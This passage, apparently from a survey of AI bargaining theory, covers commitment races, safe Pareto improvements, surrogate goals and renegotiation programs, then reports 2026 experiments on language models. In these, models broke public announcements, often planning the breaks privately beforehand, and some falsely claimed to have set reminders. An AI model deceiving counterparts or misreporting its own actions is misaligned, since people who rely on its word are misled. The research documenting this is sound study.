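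DiGiovanni doubts that everyone would take part in the procedure. An AI that is confident its opponent will back down, and doesn't much mind conflict, may worry that joining would remove the opponent's fear of conflict and so encourage larger demands. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but to make the promise credible it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the AI had stayed out. DiGiovanni still expects extreme demands to be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, but he objects to treating this as certain.

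### Updateless decision theory

Another reply is that an agent doesn't need to hurry to commit if it can always act later as it would earlier have wanted to commit to acting. Updateless decision theory describes such an agent, which follows the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs, whatever it learns afterwards. In the usual example, a stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he gives you $1,000 if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you money. But before the toss, the policy of paying is worth about 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays. Similarly, it could learn that a rival has locked in a demand of 80 and still refuse, if refusing such demands had looked like the best policy beforehand.

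DiGiovanni grants that this would solve part of the problem if the agent could convince others that it reasons this way, which he considers a big assumption. An updateless agent could still correct a commitment that was simply careless. For example, if one of Kokotajlo's two AIs had never heard of the other's definition of fairness, it could take that definition into account when they met.

But if two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. When both demand 80, each locks if it starts out believing that the other has less than a 60% chance of locking. The agents may start with different beliefs, and if both are too optimistic, they fight. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Agents therefore have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible, while their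 beliefs are still poorly informed.

Defenders of the theory correctly object that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and let its actions depend on what it learns, as long as doing so looked useful beforehand. But the agent must still decide from its starting beliefs whether a rival's demand should change its own. If so, the rival can exploit this by demanding more, and if not, the two demands may clash. An agent could compromise by updating on the results of its own reasoning but not on what it observes. It would then never have a reason to stop thinking, but it might still lose to a rival that had committed itself, expecting the agent to work this out and yield.

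### Would superintelligence solve it easily?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have no reason to rush. It can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before reading the other side's commitment. Both sides could then choose moderate demands and attach punishments that grow with the size of the clash. In the post's example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, which is much better than a war over the 2% by which their demands exceed the pie.

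This works well for small overlaps, but the damage grows quickly as the overlap increases. If each side demands 60% and applies the same rule to anything the other takes above 40%, they end up with 20% each. If each demands two thirds or more, nothing is left. So the proposal depends on both sides guessing well, and the post assumes that superintelligent beings would.

Within days, its author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception and yield to any rival that locked itself in before it could have known about the exception. This seems harmless to the agent, because the exception can't encourage rivals that don't know about it. But if agents adopt it, locking in blindly becomes a winning move again, and the race may return. The author still thought graduated punishment could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

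DiGiovanni gives a more general reason for doubt. Greater ability helps agents reach an outcome they all want. In bargaining, the difficulty comes from other agents, who may be just as capable and want something else. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so highly capable AIs with different histories could settle on different methods. AIs could also face high-stakes disputes long before they were superintelligent, and make binding commitments based on whatever they understood at the time.

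## Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals in theory

The remedies for commitment races are meant to stop demands from clashing. Another approach is to reduce the harm when demands clash anyway.

Done carelessly, this can backfire. In the locking model, two sides each locked in a demand of 80 out of 100 or waited, and got nothing if both locked. Suppose a fight now leaves each side with *c* instead of nothing. For a demand of *D*, the equilibrium chance that each side locks becomes

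*q* = (*D* − 50) / (50 − *c*).

If *c* rises from 0 to 10, each side locks 75% of the time instead of 60%, and the chance of a fight rises from 36% to 56%. Each side's average payoff falls from 32 to 27.5, although fights do less damage. If both sides still locked 60% of the time, the average would rise to 35.6.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is meant to achieve that better result by having the parties make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were as harmful as before. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

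The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose 2026 research agenda is about SPIs, sees two main attractions in them. The parties don't have to agree on what a fair division would be, the issue that set Kokotajlo's two AIs against each other. They also keep their bargaining power, because each makes the same demands as before. The agenda mentions single combat as a historical precedent. As with Powell's coin toss, the parties need some way to bind the loser to the result.

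### The formal definition

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the formal theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, each player delegates the game to a representative whose strategic skill it trusts. By default, the players tell their representatives to play the game as well as they can. But the players can also agree to have their representatives consider only some of the strategies and value the outcomes differently than the players do.

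Let *G* be the original game and *G*′ the game that results from the new instructions. Write Π(*G*) for the outcome that would occur in *G*, which nobody needs to know. *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every player *i*,

whatever Π(*G*) turns out to be, and if at least one player does strictly better in at least one possible case. The payoffs *u*ᵢ are always those of the original players, even if their representatives have other goals.

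To compare the two games without knowing how either would end, Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions. The first is that players never choose strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the other players do, and that removing these actions doesn't change how anyone plays the rest of the game. The second is that players treat games with the same structure alike. Two games have the same structure if their actions correspond one to one and each player's payoffs in one game are a rescaling of its payoffs in the other, *v* → *mv* + *b*, with *m* greater than zero.

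Rescaling payoffs is like converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The numbers change, but the same option has the higher expected payoff. The assumption could still fail for players whose choices depend on a game's description.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Other players must be able to verify any new goals a player gives its representative, which requires a good deal of insight into how the representative makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that need only promises whose violation others can detect by watching the game. Courts or concern for reputation can enforce such promises, and the original players can play the game themselves.

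The simplest commitment that might be a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a promise not to use certain actions. But deciding whether any such promise would be an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

Token games are more tractable. In a token game, the players promise to act in the real game according to the result of a symbolic one, then announce symbolic moves that have no effect in themselves. They could write their moves on paper and reveal them together, or use a cryptographic commitment scheme. If they have promised to choose randomly, they can use a public source of random numbers so that everyone can check the choice. A computer can quickly determine whether a game has an SPI of this type. A two-player game has none if ordinary play could lead to two or more efficient outcomes with different payoffs. In ordinary Chicken, for example, both outcomes in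 which only one driver swerves are efficient, so any change that helps one driver would hurt the other.

If all the players can also prove what they would have done by default, they can promise to replace any inefficient outcome with a better one. A safe Pareto improvement therefore exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after the players drop dominated actions. But a player's default choice is private information, and people have no reliable way to prove it.

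### A worked example

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players of a token game pay each other. Their main example is a version of Chicken in which the second player has a third option, to concede.

| Chicken with Concede | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
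| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never concedes, because swerving is better for it whatever player 1 does. Under the assumption about dominated actions, the players play as if the last column weren't there. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. The players can share this surplus if they agree how to divide it.

They agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will lead to these payoffs:

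| Token game | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff *v* in the original game has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. So −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. The players produce the new payoffs as follows:

| What they write | What they do in the real game | Payment | Payoffs |
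|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 "dare", player 2 "swerve" | Player 2 concedes (8, 0) | Player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 "swerve", player 2 "dare" | Player 2 concedes (8, 0) | Player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | Player 2 concedes (8, 0) | Player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |
| Both "dare" | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | None | −2, −2 |

The probability in the last row comes from solving −9*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = −2, which gives *x* = 5/12. So a symbolic crash leads to a real one about 42% of the time.

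The players could remove any risk of a real crash by sharing the 8 in every case, but then a player who had expected 5 from the original game would refuse to take part. If each got 4 when both wrote "dare", writing "dare" would always be better than writing "swerve", so both would write "dare" and get 4.

The players have the same reasons to dare or swerve in the token game as in the original game. In the original game, a player who dares instead of swerving loses 10 if the other dares and gains 2 if the other swerves. Daring is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the other player dares is less than one in six. In the token game, the loss is 5 and the gain is 1, so the threshold is still one in six.

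Suppose each player is sure that the other will swerve. Each expects 5, but they can share at most 8, so no fixed division will satisfy both. Each can still accept the token game, in which it also expects 5. If a player has any doubt that the other will swerve, it strictly prefers the token game, because every outcome except its favourite is better for it than in the original game. When both are wrong, each gets −2 instead of −9. If they instead play the equilibrium in which each dares one time in six, the token game raises each player's average payoff from 2.67 to 3.83.

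### Destroying, transferring and insuring payoffs

The players can sometimes create an SPI by promising to destroy part of their own payoffs, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call burning utility. This can help because a token game must keep the structure of the original, and an outcome that gives one player too much can break that structure. In one of their examples, an outcome that gives the players 4 and 0 has to become one that gives them 5 and 0. The players can do this by choosing an outcome that gives them 5 each, after which the second player destroys its 5. In two-player games without an ordinary token-game SPI, burning can benefit only one of the players.

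Payments can make an SPI possible in more games, including some with no dominated actions. Suppose Concede is removed from Chicken with Concede, and player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when it dares and player 2 swerves. The largest total is now 7, and the players can use the surplus in the other outcomes. Each of player 1's payoffs *v* becomes 0.8*v* + 1.2, while player 2's stay the same. Player 1 then gets −6 instead of −9 after a symbolic crash.

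If player 1 gets 5 as before, every outcome except a crash has a total of 6, and payments between the players can't produce an SPI, but an outside party can make one possible. The players promise to swerve in the real game whatever they write, so they never really crash. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff it would have had from really doing what it wrote. After a symbolic crash, each has 3 from swerving and pays 12 to the outsider, which leaves it with −9. The outsider buys the right to these payments in advance. If it expects each player to write "dare" one time in six, a payment of 24 one time in 36 is worth 2/3 to it. The players share the price, and their average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows.

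This reverses ordinary insurance, because the players receive money at the start and pay when things go badly. The outsider must have no influence on the game, and the players must not learn the price until they have played, since they could infer from it how likely the outsider thinks a clash is. They must also be able to pay a sum whose loss would be as bad for them as the disaster itself, which is realistic in a commercial dispute but much less so in a war.

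Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often these methods work by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games with an SPI that can benefit both players |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 8% | 8% |
| Giving representatives new goals | 6% | 6% |
| Giving representatives new goals, with payments | 12% | 12% |
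| Token game | 9% | 8% |
| Token game with burning | 11% | 8% |
| Token game with payments | 46% | 13% |

Allowing payments gives many more games an SPI, but in most of these additional games only one player can gain, as in the Chicken example with a payoff of 6. The experiment excluded outside buyers because an SPI with their help exists in almost any game whose total payoff can vary. The percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they are weak evidence of how often real disputes have an SPI, because the payoffs in real disputes aren't random.

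### Surrogate goals

SPIs grew out of a narrower idea about threats. An agent adds to its goals something it did not previously care about, in the hope that others will threaten this instead of what it originally valued. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

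In the earlier example of a threat, the threatener demanded 5, and if it carried out the threat, it would lose 10 and the target would lose 20. Suppose the target refuses one time in four, perhaps because it misjudges the threatener's resolve, and the threatener then carries out the threat. Now suppose the target visibly edits its goals so that it dislikes the appearance of a certain meaningless number on a public website as much as it dislikes the original harm. It then gives in to a threat to publish the number just as often as it gave in to the original threat. The threatener loses 9 if it publishes the number, instead of 10.

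| Average payoff | Threat against the original goals | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener | 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 10 = 1.25 | 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 9 = 1.5 |
| Target, by its original goals | −0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 20 = −8.75 | −0.75 × 5 = −3.75 |

The threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate goal, and the target loses much less, as judged by its original goals. The target is no harder to threaten than before and still gives in three times out of four, so it benefits only when bargaining fails.

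The surrogate threat has to be slightly more attractive than the original one, or the threatener has no reason to switch. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) points out that this weakens the target's bargaining position. It models the payment *R* with the Nash bargaining solution. If a threat is fully credible and would cost the target *T* and the threatener *C*, the solution maximizes (*T* − *R*)(*C* + *R*), so

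*R* = (*T* − *C*) / 2.

With *T* = 20 and *C* = 10, the payment is 5, as in the example. If *C* falls to 9, the payment rises to 5.5. A target that refuses a quarter of the time still does far better than before. But if it refuses only one time in a hundred, its average loss by its original goals rises from 5.15 to about 5.45, because it pays more in nearly every case and rarely avoids any harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes surrogate goals as an approximate SPI. The cost difference should be as small as possible.

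A small difference is hard to achieve when the target doesn't know how burdensome the threats are for the threatener. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information among the main obstacles. The threatener will ignore the surrogate threat if it is too burdensome, and can demand more if it is too easy to make. The threatener may also doubt that the target cares about the surrogate goal, and prefer a threat it knows will work. The target can compensate the threatener for this risk by making the surrogate threat even easier to make, but then the target loses more with every concession.

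The target doesn't need to change its goals in general. It could instead adopt a policy of giving in to surrogate threats exactly as often as it would have given in to equally credible threats against its original goals. Researchers have since tried to train or instruct language models to behave this way.

### Renegotiation programs

A surrogate goal changes what a threatener attacks. A renegotiation program leaves the original dispute alone until bargaining has failed, and then looks for a less harmful outcome. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study such programs in program games. In simplified form, the program works like this:

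```
play(other_program):
    if other_program is not a renegotiation program:
        return my_default(other_program)

    result = outcome of my_default against other_default

    if my_proposal(result) == other_proposal(result):
        return my part of the proposed outcome
    else:
        return my part of result
```

Each program proposes only outcomes that are at least as good for both sides as what the two defaults would produce. It can work out what they would produce because it can read the other's default, so the players don't have to prove separately what they would have done.

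The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over which values to give a successor. By default, A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. When they use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but each also proposes that if these clash, both should try to seize control without using doomsday devices. They still end up in conflict, but it is much less destructive.

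Both sides do at least as well if both use such programs and their proposals match. But each player submits its program without knowing what the other will submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under one main assumption, a player never expects to lose by turning its default into a renegotiation program. The assumption is that the other program won't punish renegotiation, meaning that when no renegotiation takes place, it responds as it would have to the default alone. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or makes a different proposal, the result is then the same as under the default. If the proposals match, the result is at least as good. The proof doesn't require the players to be in a Nash equilibrium or to have accurate beliefs about each other, which is important because DiGiovanni doubts that AI bargainers would reach an equilibrium.

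The proposals may not match, however. A more elaborate program makes agreement more likely by specifying a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. As with a programming language, the players must use the same rule but have no reason to prefer a particular one, because each can get the same results under another rule by adjusting its set.

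DiGiovanni and colleagues show that with these programs, the players can each guarantee themselves at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver −10, the efficient outcomes range from one driver's victory to the other's, and a driver's lowest payoff among them is −1, from giving way completely. The first driver's program can offer any outcome that gives the second driver exactly −1 and the first at least −1, and the second driver's program can do the same with the roles reversed. The offers overlap where both get −1, which the drivers can produce by agreeing to both swerve with 90% probability and crash with 10%. They then lose 1 each on average instead of 10.

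These offers are safe because they never give the other side more than it would get by conceding, so it gains nothing by provoking a clash. A more generous offer might leave the first driver worse off. For example, if the first driver's program also accepted 0 for both, the rule might pick that outcome against an opponent whose program would otherwise have let the first driver have 1. The result again depends on assumptions about punishment, in particular that the other program won't withdraw offers it would otherwise have made.

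The guarantee's value depends on the dispute. It rules out any outcome that is worse for a side than surrender, which would include most catastrophic wars. But in the first bargaining example, two sides could divide 100 or fight and get 40 each. A side that surrendered everything would get 0, which is worse than fighting, so the guarantee would not prevent the fight, though the sides might still agree on a lottery.

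Repeated renegotiation doesn't necessarily produce much more than the guaranteed minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct a case in which each side expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, so each makes only tiny offers before then. They barely improve on the minimum, however many rounds there are.

### Disagreement over which improvement to use

A game can have several SPIs, and each side may prefer a different one. In Chicken with Concede, for example, the players could instead use payments to add 2 to either player 1's or player 2's original payoff in every outcome. Both changes are SPIs, but each player prefers the one that raises their own payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Disagreement over which SPI to use could bring back the conflict that the SPI was meant to soften.

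Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often this disagreement arises in their random games, treating every outcome of the original game as equally likely. When token games with payments could benefit both players, the players preferred different SPIs in about 63% of cases. When the players could only give their representatives new goals, this happened in about 3%. Payments therefore create more opportunities for SPIs but also more disagreement over which one to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that each player knows how much the other values each SPI. In practice, that value depends on what the other player expects from the original game, and that player may have reason to misrepresent its expectations.

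The offers in DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs partly solve the problem, because players can reach the guaranteed minimum without first agreeing on an SPI. They can still disagree about how to improve on that minimum. If nobody bargains differently in the meantime, a failure to agree at worst leaves them with the original game.

### The gap in the justification

Oesterheld points out, and the Center on Long-Term Risk restates, that showing an SPI is better for everyone than a certain default doesn't show that it is better than every other strategy. In Chicken with Concede, both players prefer the token game to the default of playing the original game in the usual way. But player 1 could refuse to take part and visibly commit to daring. If player 2 then swerves, player 1 gets 5, more than the average of 3.83 it would get in the token game if each player writes "dare" one time in six. The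 proof that the token game is an SPI doesn't rule this out, because it compares the token game only with that default.

One reply is to look for changes that improve on any default. Renegotiation programs come close to this. A player who wants to commit to daring can make "always dare" the default of its renegotiation program and still avoid the worst of a crash if the other player does the same. It then matters whether each player wants to add renegotiation to its default, a question DiGiovanni and colleagues answer under their assumptions.

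Oesterheld has also discussed having an agent adopt a surrogate goal first and consider other commitments only afterwards. By then the agent cares about the surrogate goal and will weigh threats against it like any other threats. Because this reply depends on the order, an agent that has already made its other commitments can't use it.

### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

Bargainers who expect an SPI to make conflict less harmful may demand more, just as people with insurance may take more risks. An SPI takes the original demands as given and does not itself raise them, but an agent may choose those demands with the SPI in mind. The other side would then have reason to refuse the SPI.

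The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed two conditions that an agent could meet to reassure the other side. Participation independence requires the agent's demands to be the same as if the other side had not taken part in the SPI, so the other side can't weaken its bargaining position by taking part. Foreknowledge independence requires the agent's demands to be the same as if it had known, before choosing them, that the other side would not take part.

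An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part in an SPI, because it expects the SPI to limit the damage from conflict. If it had known that the other side would not take part, it would have demanded only 50%. If the other side does not take part and demands 50%, the two fight without an SPI to limit the damage, even though they would have divided the resource evenly if the agent had never heard of SPIs.

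When players submit renegotiation programs simultaneously, they automatically satisfy participation independence, because neither can adjust its default to the other's choice and the programs use the same defaults whether or not they renegotiate. Foreknowledge independence is harder to satisfy, because an agent's beliefs about the other side can influence its default. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The case for participation independence is clearer, since it directly protects the party deciding whether to join. Foreknowledge independence matters most while SPIs are still uncommon, because agents will then often meet others that don't use them.

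Neither condition stops an agent that doesn't use SPIs from bargaining harder against those that do. The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation rules this out, and it is easiest to defend when agents respond to the details of each other's programs. But an agent that fears being exploited if it looks too closely might check only whether its opponent uses SPIs, and demand more from an opponent that does. The Center credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with noticing another weakness in the offers described above. In the published version, a program makes these offers to any opponent with a suitable renegotiation program, including one that renegotiates more aggressively because it can count on them. Making the offers only to opponents that don't do this appears to fix the problem, but the Center has not yet confirmed this formally. It also has yet to check whether the results hold when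 one agent commits before the other, though its unpublished work suggests that the core argument does.

All this is easier to check in a program game than in practice, because a player there can read what the other program would have demanded in different circumstances. DiGiovanni doubted that real agents could prove what they would have demanded. Surrogate goals may require less proof, since a counterpart might need to verify only that an agent has changed its goals and that its owner has fully handed over the bargaining. The agent would then set its own demands, and it would stand to lose something it cared about if they led to conflict. But if the owner set the demands first, knowing that threats would target a goal the owner didn't care about, the owner would have little reason to keep them moderate. Whether others accept a surrogate goal could therefore depend on whether the agent adopts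 it before the demands are set. A developer that forbids its AI to change its goals under any circumstances could rule out surrogate goals by mistake.

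## Tests of whether language models keep promises and use contracts

Most of the arrangements described so far work only if the parties keep their agreements. In 2026 several research groups used small games and simulated negotiations to test whether language models keep their word when nothing binds them, and whether they make good use of contracts and other binding devices.

### Announcements the models did not choose

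*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from six developers in six games for groups of three to five. A single model read the rules, the action it had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements, then chose its real action in private. The announcements were cheap talk, since the rules set no penalty for departing from them. For every distinct combination of announcements, the researchers asked each model five times and used its most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

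Departing from an announced action can be good for everyone. In one of the games, three fishermen share a lake, and each catches up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose the model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each. The lake will collapse if all three keep to this, because the total is ten, but the model can save it by catching one fish instead. Models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

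It is doubtful whether any of these departures broke a promise. A promise normally binds people because they chose to make it and someone else relies on it. Here the experimenters wrote the announcement, the other players did not exist, and the prompt told the model to maximize its own payout. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model would probably depart from its own announcement if it departs from an assigned one. But a model could disregard a statement it did not write and still honour one it did.

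A model that ignored its own announcement would still sometimes match it by chance. It would depart from it in 50% of cases in the three games with two actions and 83% in the three games with six, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini's average was exactly 66.7%, with almost exactly this pattern across the games. The average for all nine models was 56.6%, only ten points lower. This is better evidence that most models give an assigned announcement little weight than that they are treacherous. Qwen3-30B was an exception in one game, where it always paid its announced contribution into a shared fund, although paying less would have earned it more.

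The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 departures. About half never mentioned the announcement, including 19% of Qwen3-235B's explanations and 83% of GPT-5-mini's. Shi and colleagues conclude that most departures came from unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and some developers filter the reasoning outsiders can see, so a model may have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

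### Announcements of their own

In a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then acted. It then saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others, and these ratings appeared in its next planning prompt. The table shows how often agents acted against their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

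| Game | The players' problem | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Splitting the bill evenly rewards expensive orders | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must give up a gain or everyone loses | 29% | 62% | 66% |
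| Public Goods | Players share a fund whether or not they contribute | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | The reward depends on whoever makes the least effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Each model's honesty depended heavily on the game. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had written more than 90% of the breaks into their private plans beforehand. The announcements they planned to break were false from the start, so the doubt about the assigned announcements does not apply to them. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned fewer than 5% of its breaks and usually changed its plan after hearing the others. But a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. The planning prompt also had agents state separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

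Broken announcements did not always lead to bad results. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment than a cheap one and adds 6 to the bill, but that diner pays only 1.2 of it. Each diner therefore always does better by ordering the expensive dish, but each gets 2 if all five order it and 3 if none do. The Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 on average. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00.

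Honesty did not guarantee cooperation either. In the Public Goods game, players get 5 each if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes fully. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, while GPT-5.2's fell slightly, from 5.12 to 5.03. The GPT-5.2 agents had learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute little.

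When the researchers mixed models, some did much worse than others. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. The gaps lasted for all ten rounds and were wider when Llama announced last. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as binding and adjusts to them, while the other two models treat them as non-binding.

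The paper's own figures only partly support this. When Llama announced first among Claude agents, its orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while their orders matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time. Llama may simply have ordered the cheap dish more often regardless of the announcements, as it did in groups made up only of Llama agents. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than the others, so the disadvantage also depended on which models were in the group. A developer therefore can't tell from tests on copies of one model how it will fare among other models.

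### Promises that an agent cannot carry out

An agent can also make a promise in good faith that it has no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot that runs only when its user writes to it cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that the agent's tools and operating arrangements give it no way to carry out. The agent may lack the necessary tool, may not be running at the right time, or may depend on someone it cannot instruct. Anyone who knows how the agent is set up can detect such a promise as soon as the agent makes it.

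The researchers gave four small open models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about their set-up, 45.9% of their replies failed. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and claimed an action they had not taken, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%. Even with a scheduling tool, 14.8% of replies failed, and the models sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool to set it. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, mostly because it said what it could not do.

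Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the small models the facts about their set-up reduced failures to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Strict instructions to use the right tool or admit they couldn't meet the request reduced failures by 40.6 percentage points when models had no tools, but models with a scheduler refused 8.8 points more of the requests they could have met. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite faulty ones reduced failures by 42.5 points without tools and increased needless refusals by only 0.8 points with a scheduler.

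The absolute rates are uncertain. The automatic checker counted some honest replies as failures, and correcting for this could lower the 45.9% rate to 31.5%. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these requests led to more failures than those people had made to voice assistants. GPT-6.1 Sol judged every reply, including its own.

These requests involved no bargaining, but the same problem could arise in a negotiation. An agent that promises to pay next month or to forget a secret depends on software and people outside the model to keep its word. Even if the model is honest, the other side therefore needs to know what the agent's operator has enabled it to do.

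### Mediators, contracts and repeated play

Other experiments gave models ways to make cooperation worthwhile. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but self-interest leads to a worse result. In the unmodified games, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. The researchers then added repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts.

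A Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Conitzer's example of Red and Blue shows how a mediator works. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate their decisions to it, and defect on behalf of the delegating player if only one does.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
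| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse than either of the other choices, and it is the best reply to a player who also delegates. This makes delegation a conditional commitment, much like Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, except that neither player has to read the other's code because both can rely on the mediator.

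A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must transfer 2 points to the cooperator. The lone defector then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Each player now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

With repetition, the same two players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. If one player responds to a defection by never cooperating again, the other can expect a total of 7 (3 + 4 × 1) from defecting at once and 10 (5 × 2) from cooperating throughout. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's record. One version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others.

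Tewolde and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Mechanism | Average payoff with equal shares of all models | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with records of partners' partners | 0.23 | not measured |
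| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in these games, so the differences come from how well the models used them. With mediators and contracts, each model proposed a rule and the players voted on which to adopt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In most groups, every player approved at least one proposal, so it was often enough for one model to write a good one. With reputation, the models had no rule to adopt, and each had to decide from a partner's record whether to cooperate.

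The simulated selection started with equal shares of the six models, and those with higher payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and it died out because the others exploited it. Under a mediator, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate and got lower payoffs than the other models. As they became rarer, the remaining models increasingly met partners that delegated, and cooperation became universal. Selection favoured cooperation under the mechanisms because they gave it higher payoffs.

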